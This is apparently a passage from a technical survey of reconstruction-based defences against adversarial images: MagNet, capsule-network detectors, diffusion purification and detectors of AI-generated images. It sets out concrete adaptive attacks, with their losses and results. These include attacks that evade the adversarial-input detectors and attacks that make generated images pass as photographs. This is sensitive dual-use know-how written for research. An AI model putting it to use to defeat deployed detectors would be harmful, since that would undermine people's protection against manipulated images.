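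1. An autoencoder $A$ copies the input $x$. A detector computes the reconstruction error $\|x-A(x)\|$ and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. The classifier computes class probabilities for both the input and its copy. A second type of detector rejects the input if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.
3. If every detector accepts the input, an autoencoder called the reformer replaces it with a copy, and the classifier labels the copy.

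Meng and Chen measure the error in the L2 norm and in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose one copy is wrong by 0.5 at a single pixel, and another is wrong by 0.01 at 100 pixels. The first copy has an error of 0.5 in both norms, while the second has an L1 error of 1.0 and an L2 error of 0.1. The L1 norm is more sensitive to small errors spread over the image, and the L2 norm is more sensitive to large errors in a few places.

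The second type of detector uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities for the input and its copy, and $M$ is their average, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities for the input and its reconstructed copy agree. When a classifier is confident, even a large change in the logits can barely change the softmax probabilities. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 20 and 0 for the input and 10 and 0 for the copy. The first class has a probability above 0.9999 in both cases, and the divergence is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With $T=10$, the two probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to 0.018.

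MagNet needs no adversarial images for training, which should stop it from specialising in one attack. Even the thresholds come from natural images alone. The defender chooses a tolerable false positive rate and sets the lowest threshold that respects it. (The paper prints "highest", but a high enough threshold would reject nothing at all.)

The networks are very small. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and no layer that shrinks the image, so each value in the copy depends only on a 7×7 patch of the input. This makes the network closer to a learned smoothing filter than to a model of the surface on which natural photographs lie. It can learn that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but it can't detect whether the whole picture looks like a frog.

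### What MagNet achieved against unaware attackers

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attacks that targeted the classifier alone. They counted an adversarial image as correctly handled if MagNet either rejected it or gave it the right label. The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the accuracy of the undefended classifiers to zero, but MagNet correctly handled 99.5% of the MNIST images and 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its lowest scores in these tests were 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10.

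Accuracy on natural images fell by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the CIFAR-10 drop small, though it means about 40% more errors.

MagNet's reformer and detectors worked best on different images. As the attacker demanded more confidence in the wrong label, the images moved further from their originals, the reformer repaired fewer of them, and the detectors caught more. On CIFAR-10, neither did well at medium confidence, although MagNet still handled more than 80% of the images correctly.

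Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet resists an attacker with perfect knowledge. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, every resulting image fooled it. They proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or image, an idea borrowed from secret keys in cryptography. The attacker may know the design, the training data and the classifier, but not which autoencoder will process the image.

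They trained eight such autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with an extra loss term that rewarded differences between their reconstructions. On images made to fool one autoencoder, MagNet's accuracy was almost zero when it used that autoencoder, but above 90% when it used another. When it picked one at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly as expected if the attacker targets the right autoencoder one time in eight and the attack does little otherwise.

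The attack in this test was weak. It targeted one autoencoder at a time and stopped as soon as the label changed, which produces the images least likely to fool another network. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors for this experiment because the standard attack could only handle a single network.

### The attack that broke MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, gave the attacker the same knowledge: the classifier's parameters and the design of the defence, but not the parameters of the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used, and looked for an image that fooled all of theirs. If $R_j$ are the attacker's reformers and $D_j$ the detector scores, with thresholds $\tau_j$, the attack minimises

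$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c_1\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\,-\kappa\Big)+c_2\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

The first sum is the usual margin loss, computed on every reformed copy. The second penalises each detector score that exceeds its threshold and is zero once every detector accepts the image. The approach is the same as for the dropout detector, but with many autoencoders instead of many random settings.

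Carlini and Wagner also left some room for error. They set the thresholds of their local detectors to reject 1% of natural images, whereas the defender's rejected only 0.1%, so an image that passed the local detectors would probably pass the defender's too. They set $\kappa$ to 1 for the same reason.

In tests on 1,000 images with random targets, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on undefended classifiers, the mean L2 distortion rose by 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and by 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. The paper's conclusion gives a somewhat smaller increase of about 30%. A distortion of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 still typically changes each colour value by only two brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner ran the MNIST version of MagNet from its developers' code, but wrote the CIFAR-10 version themselves because the published code lacked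 it.

Keeping the parameters secret therefore did little to protect MagNet. Autoencoders with the same design and training data produce similar reconstructions, so they don't vary enough to act as a secret key.

### Attacks that ignored MagNet

MagNet's results against unaware attackers still stood, but only for the attacks its developers had tried. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner loss:

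$$c\,\ell(x')+\|x'-x\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1.$$

After each gradient step, the attack moves every pixel back towards its original value by $\beta$, or restores the original value if the pixel is within $\beta$ of it. With $\beta=0.1$, changes of 0.04, 0.25 and −0.30 become 0, 0.15 and −0.20. Pixels that matter little to the classifier keep their original values, which concentrates the change in the others.

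Lu and colleagues created adversarial images by attacking an undefended classifier, without using any information about MagNet, and then sent them to the same classifier defended by MagNet. At the best confidence setting, 90.2% of the elastic-net images got past the defence on MNIST, compared with 10% of the Carlini–Wagner images. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.8% and 52%.

The successful elastic-net images were also further from their originals, with a mean L2 distortion on MNIST of 2.80, against 1.48 for the Carlini–Wagner images. Size alone doesn't explain why the elastic-net attack got past MagNet more often. Higher confidence makes the Carlini–Wagner changes larger too, yet MagNet handled about 90% or more of those MNIST images correctly at every confidence tested. The paper's L1 figures don't help to explain it, since several are smaller than the L2 figures for the same images, which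 is impossible.

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance. On CIFAR-10 their version was clearly weaker than the original, for which Meng and Chen had reported that fewer than 20% of Carlini–Wagner images got through at any confidence. Strengthening MagNet did not stop the elastic-net attack. Adding Jensen–Shannon detectors on MNIST reduced the attack's success to 55.6%. Increasing the number of filters per layer from 3 to 256 on CIFAR-10 made MagNet better at stopping the Carlini–Wagner attack, but raised the elastic-net attack's success to 93.7%. A larger autoencoder copies its input more faithfully, perhaps including the attacker's changes.

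### How far a small change can raise the error

A short calculation shows why small changes are hard to detect by reconstruction. Let $e(x)=\|x-A(x)\|$ be the error on a natural image and let $\delta$ be a change of size $d$. Suppose the autoencoder never changes its output by more than $K$ times the change in its input, so that

$$\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|\le Kd.$$

The path from the altered image to its copy can go through the original image and the original's copy. The direct distance is no longer than the three legs of this detour, so

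$$e(x+\delta)\;\le\;\underbrace{\|\delta\|}_{d}+\underbrace{\|x-A(x)\|}_{e(x)}+\underbrace{\|A(x)-A(x+\delta)\|}_{\le Kd}\;\le\; e(x)+(1+K)\,d.$$

The change therefore raises the error by at most $(1+K)d$. If the threshold is $\tau$, every change with

$$d\le\frac{\tau-e(x)}{1+K}$$

passes the detector, whatever its direction. The numerator is usually positive because a threshold that spares 95% of natural images has to be higher than the errors of all but the worst-copied 5%. A typical image is well below it.

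Suppose, for illustration, that an image has a reconstruction error of 2.0, the threshold is 3.0 and $K=1$. A change of 0.45, the mean distortion measured for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, can raise the error to at most $2.0+2\times0.45=2.9$, so the detector accepts the altered image.

This does not prove that an attack exists, because the image must also fool the classifier, which the bound does not cover. In the example, the reformer's copy moves by at most 0.45, and whether that is enough to reach another class depends on the classifier. For larger values of $K$, the bound may not guarantee that the image passes the detector. With $K=3$, a change of 0.45 could produce an error as high as 3.8, and only changes up to 0.25 are certain to pass. A change of 0.45 may still pass, because the same argument in reverse gives a lowest possible error of 0.2. An attacker who includes the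 error in the loss searches for a change that puts the error near the low end of that range.

A defender might want an autoencoder with a small $K$, so that the attacker's changes to the input have little effect on the output. But the autoencoder also has to copy natural images well, which limits how small $K$ can be. If two natural images are 10 apart and each has an error of 1, their copies are at least 8 apart, so $K$ is at least 0.8. A network that copied everything perfectly would have $K=1$ and an error of zero for both natural and adversarial images, so low errors on natural images are useful only if the network copies other images badly.

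Carlini and Wagner saw signs that $K$ can exceed 1 in a related defence, APE-GAN, which repairs images with a generator, a network trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from natural ones. Their attack succeeded every time. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from their originals, but the repaired versions were 5.8 away, so the generator had enlarged the attack's changes. These distances do not measure $K$, because the generator also alters natural images to some extent.

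### Reconstructing an image from its predicted class

MagNet's autoencoders reconstruct an image without using its label. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) proposed a detector whose reconstruction depends on the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier labels a picture of a 6 as a 1, the detector reconstructs it as a 1, and the result should match the original poorly. The method can therefore work even if adversarial images lie on the surface of natural images, as long as they look unlike typical members of the predicted class.

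The detector uses a capsule network, in which small groups of neurons called capsules each output a vector. The final layer has one capsule per class. The length of its vector represents how confident the network is that the class is present, and its direction describes how the object looks, such as the slant or thickness of a digit. A second network redraws the image from these vectors, but only after setting all of them to zero except that of the predicted class. If $v_{f(x)}$ is the remaining vector and $r$ the second network, the detector rejects the input when

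$$\|r(v_{f(x)})-x\|_2>\theta.$$

Frosst and colleagues set $\theta$ so that 5% of natural validation images exceed it. The method also works with an ordinary convolutional network if its last hidden layer has a separate group of neurons for each class.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tests this detector more thoroughly. It reports an undetected rate, the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Unlike the true positive rate, this rate doesn't improve when the detector catches attacks that failed to fool the classifier. But it also falls when the classifier is hard to fool, even if the detector catches nothing.

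### The reconstructive attack

Frosst and colleagues had already noticed that an attacker can follow the gradient of the reconstruction error. Qin and colleagues' version, the reconstructive attack, takes two steps in each round and uses a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

1. Move every pixel value by $c\beta$ in the direction that favours the wrong label, and clip to the budget.
2. Compute the copy for the class the network now predicts. Move every value by $c(1-\beta)$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, and clip again.

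With $c=0.01$ and $\beta=0.75$, the step sizes are 0.0075 and 0.0025. Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each network and dataset. A single step on a weighted sum of the two losses was weaker. Still, neither step accounts for its effect on the other condition, a weakness that orthogonal gradient descent later addressed.

The table gives results for a perfect-knowledge attacker and random target classes. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house-number digits. "Class-based" means the copy uses only the neurons of the predicted class. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, and the second is the undetected rate.

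| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary PGD | Reconstructive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Capsule | 86% / 0% | 50.7% / 33.7% |
| | Convolutional, class-based | 95% / 0% | 98.6% / 68.1% |
| | Convolutional | 100% / 0% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Capsule | 55% / 10% | 53.7% / 29.8% |
| | Convolutional, class-based | 89% / 28% | 78.1% / 72.0% |
| | Convolutional | 98% / 19% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
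| SVHN, 0.1 | Capsule | 84% / 46% | 82.0% / 79.2% |
| | Convolutional, class-based | 99% / 90% | 99.0% / 97.9% |
| | Convolutional | 100% / 86% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

The paper's main text and appendix give different results for the class-based convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. The main text's pair, 89.8% and 84.4%, also appears in the appendix under another attack, so the table above uses the appendix figures instead.

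Qin and colleagues conclude that the attack evades their detector but fools the classifier much less often than an ordinary attack. For the capsule network, the success rate was much lower only on MNIST, where it fell from 86% to 50.7%. On the other two datasets it fell by at most about two percentage points. Of the images that fooled the capsule network, the detector missed about two thirds on MNIST and 97% on SVHN.

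The detector was weak on SVHN even against attacks not designed to evade it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack went undetected in 90% of attempts. Qin and colleagues blame the L2 distance, which measures visual similarity poorly for colour photographs. They expected the detector to do worse on ImageNet, where the network would have to reconstruct a whole scene from a representation of one object. More capable generative models, such as diffusion models, might make this easier.

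### Do the successful images still count as adversarial?

Both papers respond to these numbers by noting that many of the images that fooled the capsule network and passed its detector looked like their target class. If the attack turns a 5 into something a person would also call a 0, then "0" is the correct answer and the detector should accept the image. The budget is meant to prevent such cases, but it doesn't always.

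Frosst and colleagues supported this with randomly chosen pictures of successful attacks, several of which do resemble zeros. Qin and colleagues added that attacks on the capsule network succeeded far more often between classes that look alike, such as a shirt and a T-shirt, while the convolutional networks showed no such pattern. But neither team had people label the images, and the attacks were allowed large changes. In the 2019 paper's SVHN pictures, each value could change by up to 25 brightness levels, about three times the usual limit for small colour images.

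In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) used human judgements to test the reply. They call an attack "deflected" if the resulting image looks like the target class. They also strengthened the defence with a detector that reconstructs the image once for each class and rejects it if the reconstruction for the predicted class is not the closest to the input. The detector also classifies that reconstruction and rejects the image if the label changes.

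They then recruited people online to label 1,500 SVHN images, with five people labelling each image. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, and those on the capsule network came both from an attacker with full access and from one who had to use a substitute network. Of the substitute-network attacks that fooled the capsule network and went undetected, people labelled 69.7% as the target class, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. This large difference supports the claim that the capsule network responds to features that people also use.

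But the 69.7% is for the weaker attacker, who built attacks on a substitute. Fewer images resembled the target class when the attacker had full access. Attacks built on a substitute fooled the capsule network 28.7% of the time with ordinary PGD and 37.0% with the version that also targeted the detector, compared with 96.0% and 69.0% with full access. The substitute attacks that succeeded may well be those that changed the digit most visibly. The paper also calculates its percentages from images that the labellers agreed on, and does not make clear how it counted the others. Even on the most favourable reading, about three in ten of these images were errors.

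Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the reply fails on CIFAR-10. Even with a budget of 25/255, attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class, although they were harder to identify than clean ones. On this dataset the defence therefore has to rely on its detection rate. With a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, 28.9% of a fully informed attacker's attempts succeeded undetected. They compare this with 97.8% for the log-odds test and 98.4% for Hosseini and colleagues' trained network. However, only 46.8% of attempts fooled the capsule network at all, so the detector missed around 60% of those that did.

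The capsule network may also have been easier to fool than the attack suggested. The output of each final capsule depends on votes from capsules in an earlier layer. A process called routing reweights these votes over several rounds, favouring those that agree with the emerging answer. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs, so they left it out of their attack and computed the loss from a plain average of the votes. On a CIFAR-10 capsule network with several rounds of routing, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.031 reduced accuracy to 17.3%, while the vote attack reduced it to 4.83%. Qin and colleagues' 2020 network used only one round, so the same problem may have affected it less.

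Gu and colleagues also combined the vote attack with one that takes the detector into account, and report that the combined attack bypasses the class-conditional reconstruction detector of 2019. That alone does not answer the argument about resemblance, which depends on how people label the images. But their CIFAR-10 test of the classifier used about a third of the perturbation budget at which Qin and colleagues found no reliable resemblance, so few of the errors in that test are likely to be images that really changed class.

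## Do diffusion models make reconstruction a safer signal?

Neither MagNet's small autoencoders nor capsule networks model colour photographs well. Diffusion models, which most current image generators use, produce convincing photographs. A detector built on one should therefore have a much better model of what natural images look like.

A diffusion model combines a fixed procedure that adds noise to images with a network trained to remove it. After $t$ steps, the noisy image is

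$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0, typically over 1,000 steps. During training, the network sees noisy images and learns to predict the noise in them. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

Purification starts from the suspect image instead. The defender adds noise for a limited number of steps, uses the network to remove it, and gives the result to the classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022). With a common noise schedule, 100 steps bring $\bar\alpha_t$ to about 0.90. If brightness runs from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 levels on the 0–255 scale. Attackers are usually limited to changing each pixel by 8 levels, about a fifth of that, so the noise should mask the attacker's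 change.

Too much noise also destroys the content of the image. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell as the number of noising steps grew, while accuracy under attack was highest at a moderate number of steps. The network also usually fails to recover the original image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification rarely reverses the attacker's change and mostly smooths it into a consistent direction.

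A defender can use purification to detect attacks by comparing the model's outputs before and after it, as MagNet did with its autoencoders. *MDD* (2025) does this for speaker verification, where a model scores how well a recording matches a claimed speaker. The detector rejects a recording if purification changes that score by more than a threshold, which the defender sets using only clean recordings.

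### The expected perturbation score

A detector can also use a diffusion model without reconstructing the image. The model's network estimates the gradient of the log-probability density of noisy images, which points towards more typical images. For example, if natural values of one pixel follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the gradient at a value $x$ is $-(x-100)/400$, which is −0.025 at 110 and −0.1 at 140. Specialists call this gradient the "score", but "density gradient" avoids confusion with a detector's score.

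Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that the length of this gradient at a single noise level was an erratic guide. Against one L2 attack on ImageNet, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.88 depending on the number of noising steps. They therefore averaged the gradient over many noise levels:

$$S(x)=E_{t\sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\big].$$

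Their detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare $S(y)$ for a suspect image $y$ with $S(x_i)$ for $n$ natural images. With a single suspect and a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs, this becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=A-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\big(S(x_i),S(y)\big)+1,$$

where $A$ is the average similarity among the natural images. If $A=0.6$, a suspect with an average similarity of 0.58 to the natural images gets 0.44, and one with an average similarity of 0.2 gets 1.2. Only the middle term depends on the suspect, so the detector ranks images exactly as a kernel density estimate would. It is close to Feinman and colleagues' density detector, with density gradients in place of hidden-layer responses.

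The detector performed very well against attackers who didn't know it was there. Zhang and colleagues trained the kernel on images from the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 1/255 and tested the detector on 12 attacks. At 4/255, the AUROC was above 0.999 for every attack on their main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. At 1/255 on ImageNet, it was at least 0.95, while the density, LID and Mahalanobis detectors all stayed below 0.88. The same kind of kernel applied to raw pixels reached only about 0.71, so the density gradient helps. Checking an image took 0.04 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 seconds on ImageNet.

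However, the iterative attacks ran for only five steps, and all 12 attacks targeted only the classifier. The paper calls two of them adaptive, but neither accounts for the detector.

In one separate test, Zhang and colleagues had PGD also minimise the detector's statistic, with a weight $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 96% to 4%, and the detector's AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.915. They concluded that an image the detector scores as natural can hardly fool the classifier.

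These results suggest instead that the attack's search failed. The unaltered image is always within the budget, and a set of unaltered images would give an AUROC of about 0.5. An attack that mainly minimises the detector's statistic should therefore bring the AUROC down to about 0.5 or lower, but this one ended at 0.915 and also failed to fool the classifier. A likely cause is that the attack optimised a weighted sum of two losses. A stronger test would alternate between attacking the two networks and take many more steps.

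### Why the gradients are expensive

To attack a classifier behind a purifier, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. The attacker computes it with the chain rule, working backwards through every denoising step, each of which is a full run of a large network. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every run until the backward pass reaches them. If the results of one run take up 2 gigabytes, those of 100 runs take up 200, more than most graphics processors hold.

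Researchers have tried four ways around this. The one that takes the least compute is backward pass differentiable approximation, which calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This works well for blurring or JPEG compression, which barely alter an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient does not match what the purifier does.

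The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps, but numerical errors in the solver can make the gradient inaccurate. A surrogate process replaces the many denoising steps with a few larger ones and computes the gradient through those. Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and reruns the network during the backward pass to recompute the intermediate activations. A hundred CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte, so checkpointing saves nearly all the memory but requires extra computation.

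The choice of attack greatly affects how robust a defence appears. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares several attacks on DiffPure, including AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Purifier treated as returning its input | 81.45% |
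| PGD, adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD, surrogate process | 46.84% |

The two PGD attacks averaged gradients over repeated purifications. GDMP, a related purifier, fell further, from 75.59% when the attacker ignored its gradient to 24.06% when the attacker used the surrogate process. Both drops came from better attacks on unchanged defences. DiffPure at first seemed about as robust as the best adversarially trained network now on RobustBench, but the stronger attack showed that it was far less robust.

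Even 46.84% was probably too high. Lee and Kim attribute the figure to direct backpropagation in their text but label it a surrogate result in their table, and *ADBM* (2024) points out that the surrogate attack does not compute the full gradient. It adds that an earlier attack with checkpointing used too few steps or too few noisy samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and also found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than their developers had claimed.

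### How much of the robustness was luck?

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, yet most evaluations purified the final image only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that this underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit an image repeatedly. If an image fools the classifier on one run in five, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. They also found that averaging gradients over all possible runs can misdirect the attack's search, and proposed concentrating on the vulnerable runs.

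Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier program they examined for computing exact gradients. In some, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others omitted part of the gradient for purifiers that repeatedly use the original image while denoising. Attackers had also averaged over too few noisy copies, partly because the software processed them one at a time. *DiffBreak* corrects these faults, counts an attack as successful if any of several purifications fails, and reports robustness below 17.19%.

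*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar figure from a different procedure. Accuracy under attack fell to 16.8% when evaluators controlled the random noise so that it no longer protected the defender.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoising network is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients through it to find a change to the input that makes the *purified* image adversarial. Developers had expected the network to return any input to the region of natural images, leaving the attacker with only the classifier to fool. The paper's theorem describes the attacker as optimising the network's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

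They suggest purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. If one run in five fails independently, a vote over 11 copies fails about 1% of the time. But if the attacker can make 60% of runs fail, the vote fails about 75% of the time, so voting helps only against attacks that succeed on a minority of runs. In their tests, voting preserved some robustness to attacks with a norm budget. They then tried smoother changes, which alter neighbouring pixels together and are harder for random noise to dilute. These reduced robustness to about 0% even with voting. They distinguish this attack from those with a norm budget, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255.

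Thorough tests still require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier through a network trained to imitate it with less computation. The gradients were no more useful than random noise and accuracy stayed at 69%, so an evaluator with only enough computing power for this attack would have reported a robust defence. A direct attack ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

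The memory needed for backpropagation is less of an obstacle to attacking Zhang and colleagues' detector. The detector adds noise to separate copies of an image and evaluates the network once on each, so no evaluation depends on the one before. An attacker can backpropagate through the evaluations one at a time and add up the gradients, using no more memory than a single evaluation requires.

Purification can still be useful as part of a system. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses density gradients to set how much noise each image receives. In a version based on a single noise level, this raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 92.84% but hardly changed its accuracy under attack (47.98% before and 47.20% after).

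### Detecting generated images

Detectors that try to tell AI-generated images from photographs use the same reconstruction signal. Many target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image into a smaller array called a latent, the diffusion process runs on latents, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the result into pixels. Every generated image is therefore an output of the decoder, and the encoder and decoder together, called the autoencoder, can usually reconstruct it more accurately than they can reconstruct a photograph.

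AEROBLADE, which Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer published in 2024, measures exactly this:

$$\Delta_{\text{AEROBLADE}}(x)=d\big(x,\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big).$$

The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares how a pretrained image network responds to two pictures and is meant to reflect perceived similarity. A low value suggests a generated image. The method uses no classifier, but the user still has to choose a threshold.

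HFI subtracts the error of a blurred version $\mathcal{F}(x)$, because fine detail contributes most to the difference between real and generated images:

$$\Delta_{\text{HFI}}(x)=d\big(x,\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big)-d\big(\mathcal{F}(x),\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{F}(x)))\big).$$

Suppose a photograph has a reconstruction error of 0.30, which falls to 0.10 when the image is blurred, and a generated image has an error of 0.25, which falls to 0.20. AEROBLADE uses only the unblurred errors, 0.30 and 0.25, which are close together. HFI subtracts the blurred error from the unblurred one, which gives more widely separated values of 0.20 and 0.05.

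RDD extends HFI by also comparing an image with a rotated copy of itself. Rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs. RDD then multiplies the result by the square of a second score, which measures how well the diffusion network denoises the image's latent compared with a rotated latent.

DIRE runs an image through the whole diffusion process, forwards to noise and back, without random choices. It records the absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction at every pixel, and trains a classifier on these difference maps.

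Detectors of generated images read the error in the opposite direction from detectors of adversarial inputs, so their attackers also have opposite goals.

| What the detector looks for | Low error suggests | High error suggests | The attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Natural image | Adversarial image | Low error |
| Generated images | Generated image | Photograph | High error |

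An attacker who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph only has to raise its reconstruction error, while one hiding an adversarial example has to keep the error low and also fool a classifier. Raising the error should also be easier than keeping it low, because it can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit.

### Raising the reconstruction error

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested how easy it is. Two of them had helped develop AEROBLADE. They used PGD with 20 steps to find a change $\delta$ that maximises one of two quantities:

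$$L_{\text{latent}}=\|\mathcal{E}(x)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2,\qquad L_{\text{pixel}}=\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\delta,\;\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))\big).$$

The latent-space attack moves the compressed image as far as possible from its original position, so the decoder should reconstruct it less accurately. The pixel-space attack raises the reconstruction error directly. Both attacks require only the autoencoder, which anyone who generated the image with an open model already has.

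They altered 300 synthetic images, left 100 photographs unchanged, and ran AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD on all 400. The AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below once the attack budget reached 3/255 or 4/255. An AUROC below 0.5 means the altered images usually had higher errors than the photographs. The pixel-space attack was the stronger of the two, and RDD was slightly more robust than the other detectors.

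The attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the detector uses. Attacks made with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also worked against detectors that used the other two, although detectors with only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder tended to do best. Mild JPEG compression weakened the attacks a little, but stronger compression also made the detectors worse.

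The stronger attack, which works in pixel space, is also easier to see. At a budget of 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images was about 0.38 for this attack and 0.24 for the latent-space attack. Demchenko and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they measured similarity only numerically and did not ask people whether they could see the changes. Their samples were also small, as they acknowledge, so modest differences between detectors may not be reliable.

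The main experiments used only the part of RDD that compares images. In a smaller test on 100 Midjourney images, Demchenko and colleagues added RDD's latent score, which weakened the latent-space attack considerably and the pixel-space attack much less. The score's AUROC started near 0.5 and rose as the attack grew stronger, because the attack had moved the images away from those that the diffusion network can denoise well. Detectors of adversarial inputs look for the same shift. But neither attack included the latent score in its loss, so the improvement may not hold against an attacker who does include it.

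### Attacks on twelve detectors

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images for each of four image generators. They fitted DIRE, AEROBLADE and a third method, LaRE², to each generator, which gave 12 detectors. LaRE² adds noise to an image's latent and measures how badly the diffusion network predicts that noise. Eight of the 12 detectors include a trained classifier; the four AEROBLADE detectors need only a threshold.

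Jiang and colleagues attacked in both directions, making photographs look generated and generated images look real. With 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 detectors. They used the adjoint method to backpropagate through the diffusion process. Lee and Kim had found this method unreliable against DiffPure, but inaccurate gradients can only make an attack look weaker than it could be, so they don't cast doubt on this result.

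Jiang and colleagues also tested each altered image on detectors that used a different method and a different generator. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, which they describe as a successful evasion. But they also found that the detectors tended to put every transferred image in the same class. A detector that labels every image "real" misses all the generated ones, while one that labels every image "generated" catches them all but wrongly flags every photograph. On pure noise, AEROBLADE always output "real", while DIRE trained on one generator always output "generated". The attack therefore makes an unknown detector useless, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular fake will get through.

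### Purification and adversarial training as countermeasures

Jiang and colleagues tried to repair the altered images by purifying them with the model that had generated them. In most settings, the detectors' accuracy stayed near 50%. Purification also reduced their accuracy on clean images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Passing a photograph through a diffusion model makes it resemble the model's own output, which removes the difference that the detectors measure.

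Adversarial training gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy on clean images and then under the same 100-step attack.

| Generator | DIRE | LaRE² |
|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% / 0.0% | 74.0% / 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% / 3.4% | 75.5% / 38.5% |

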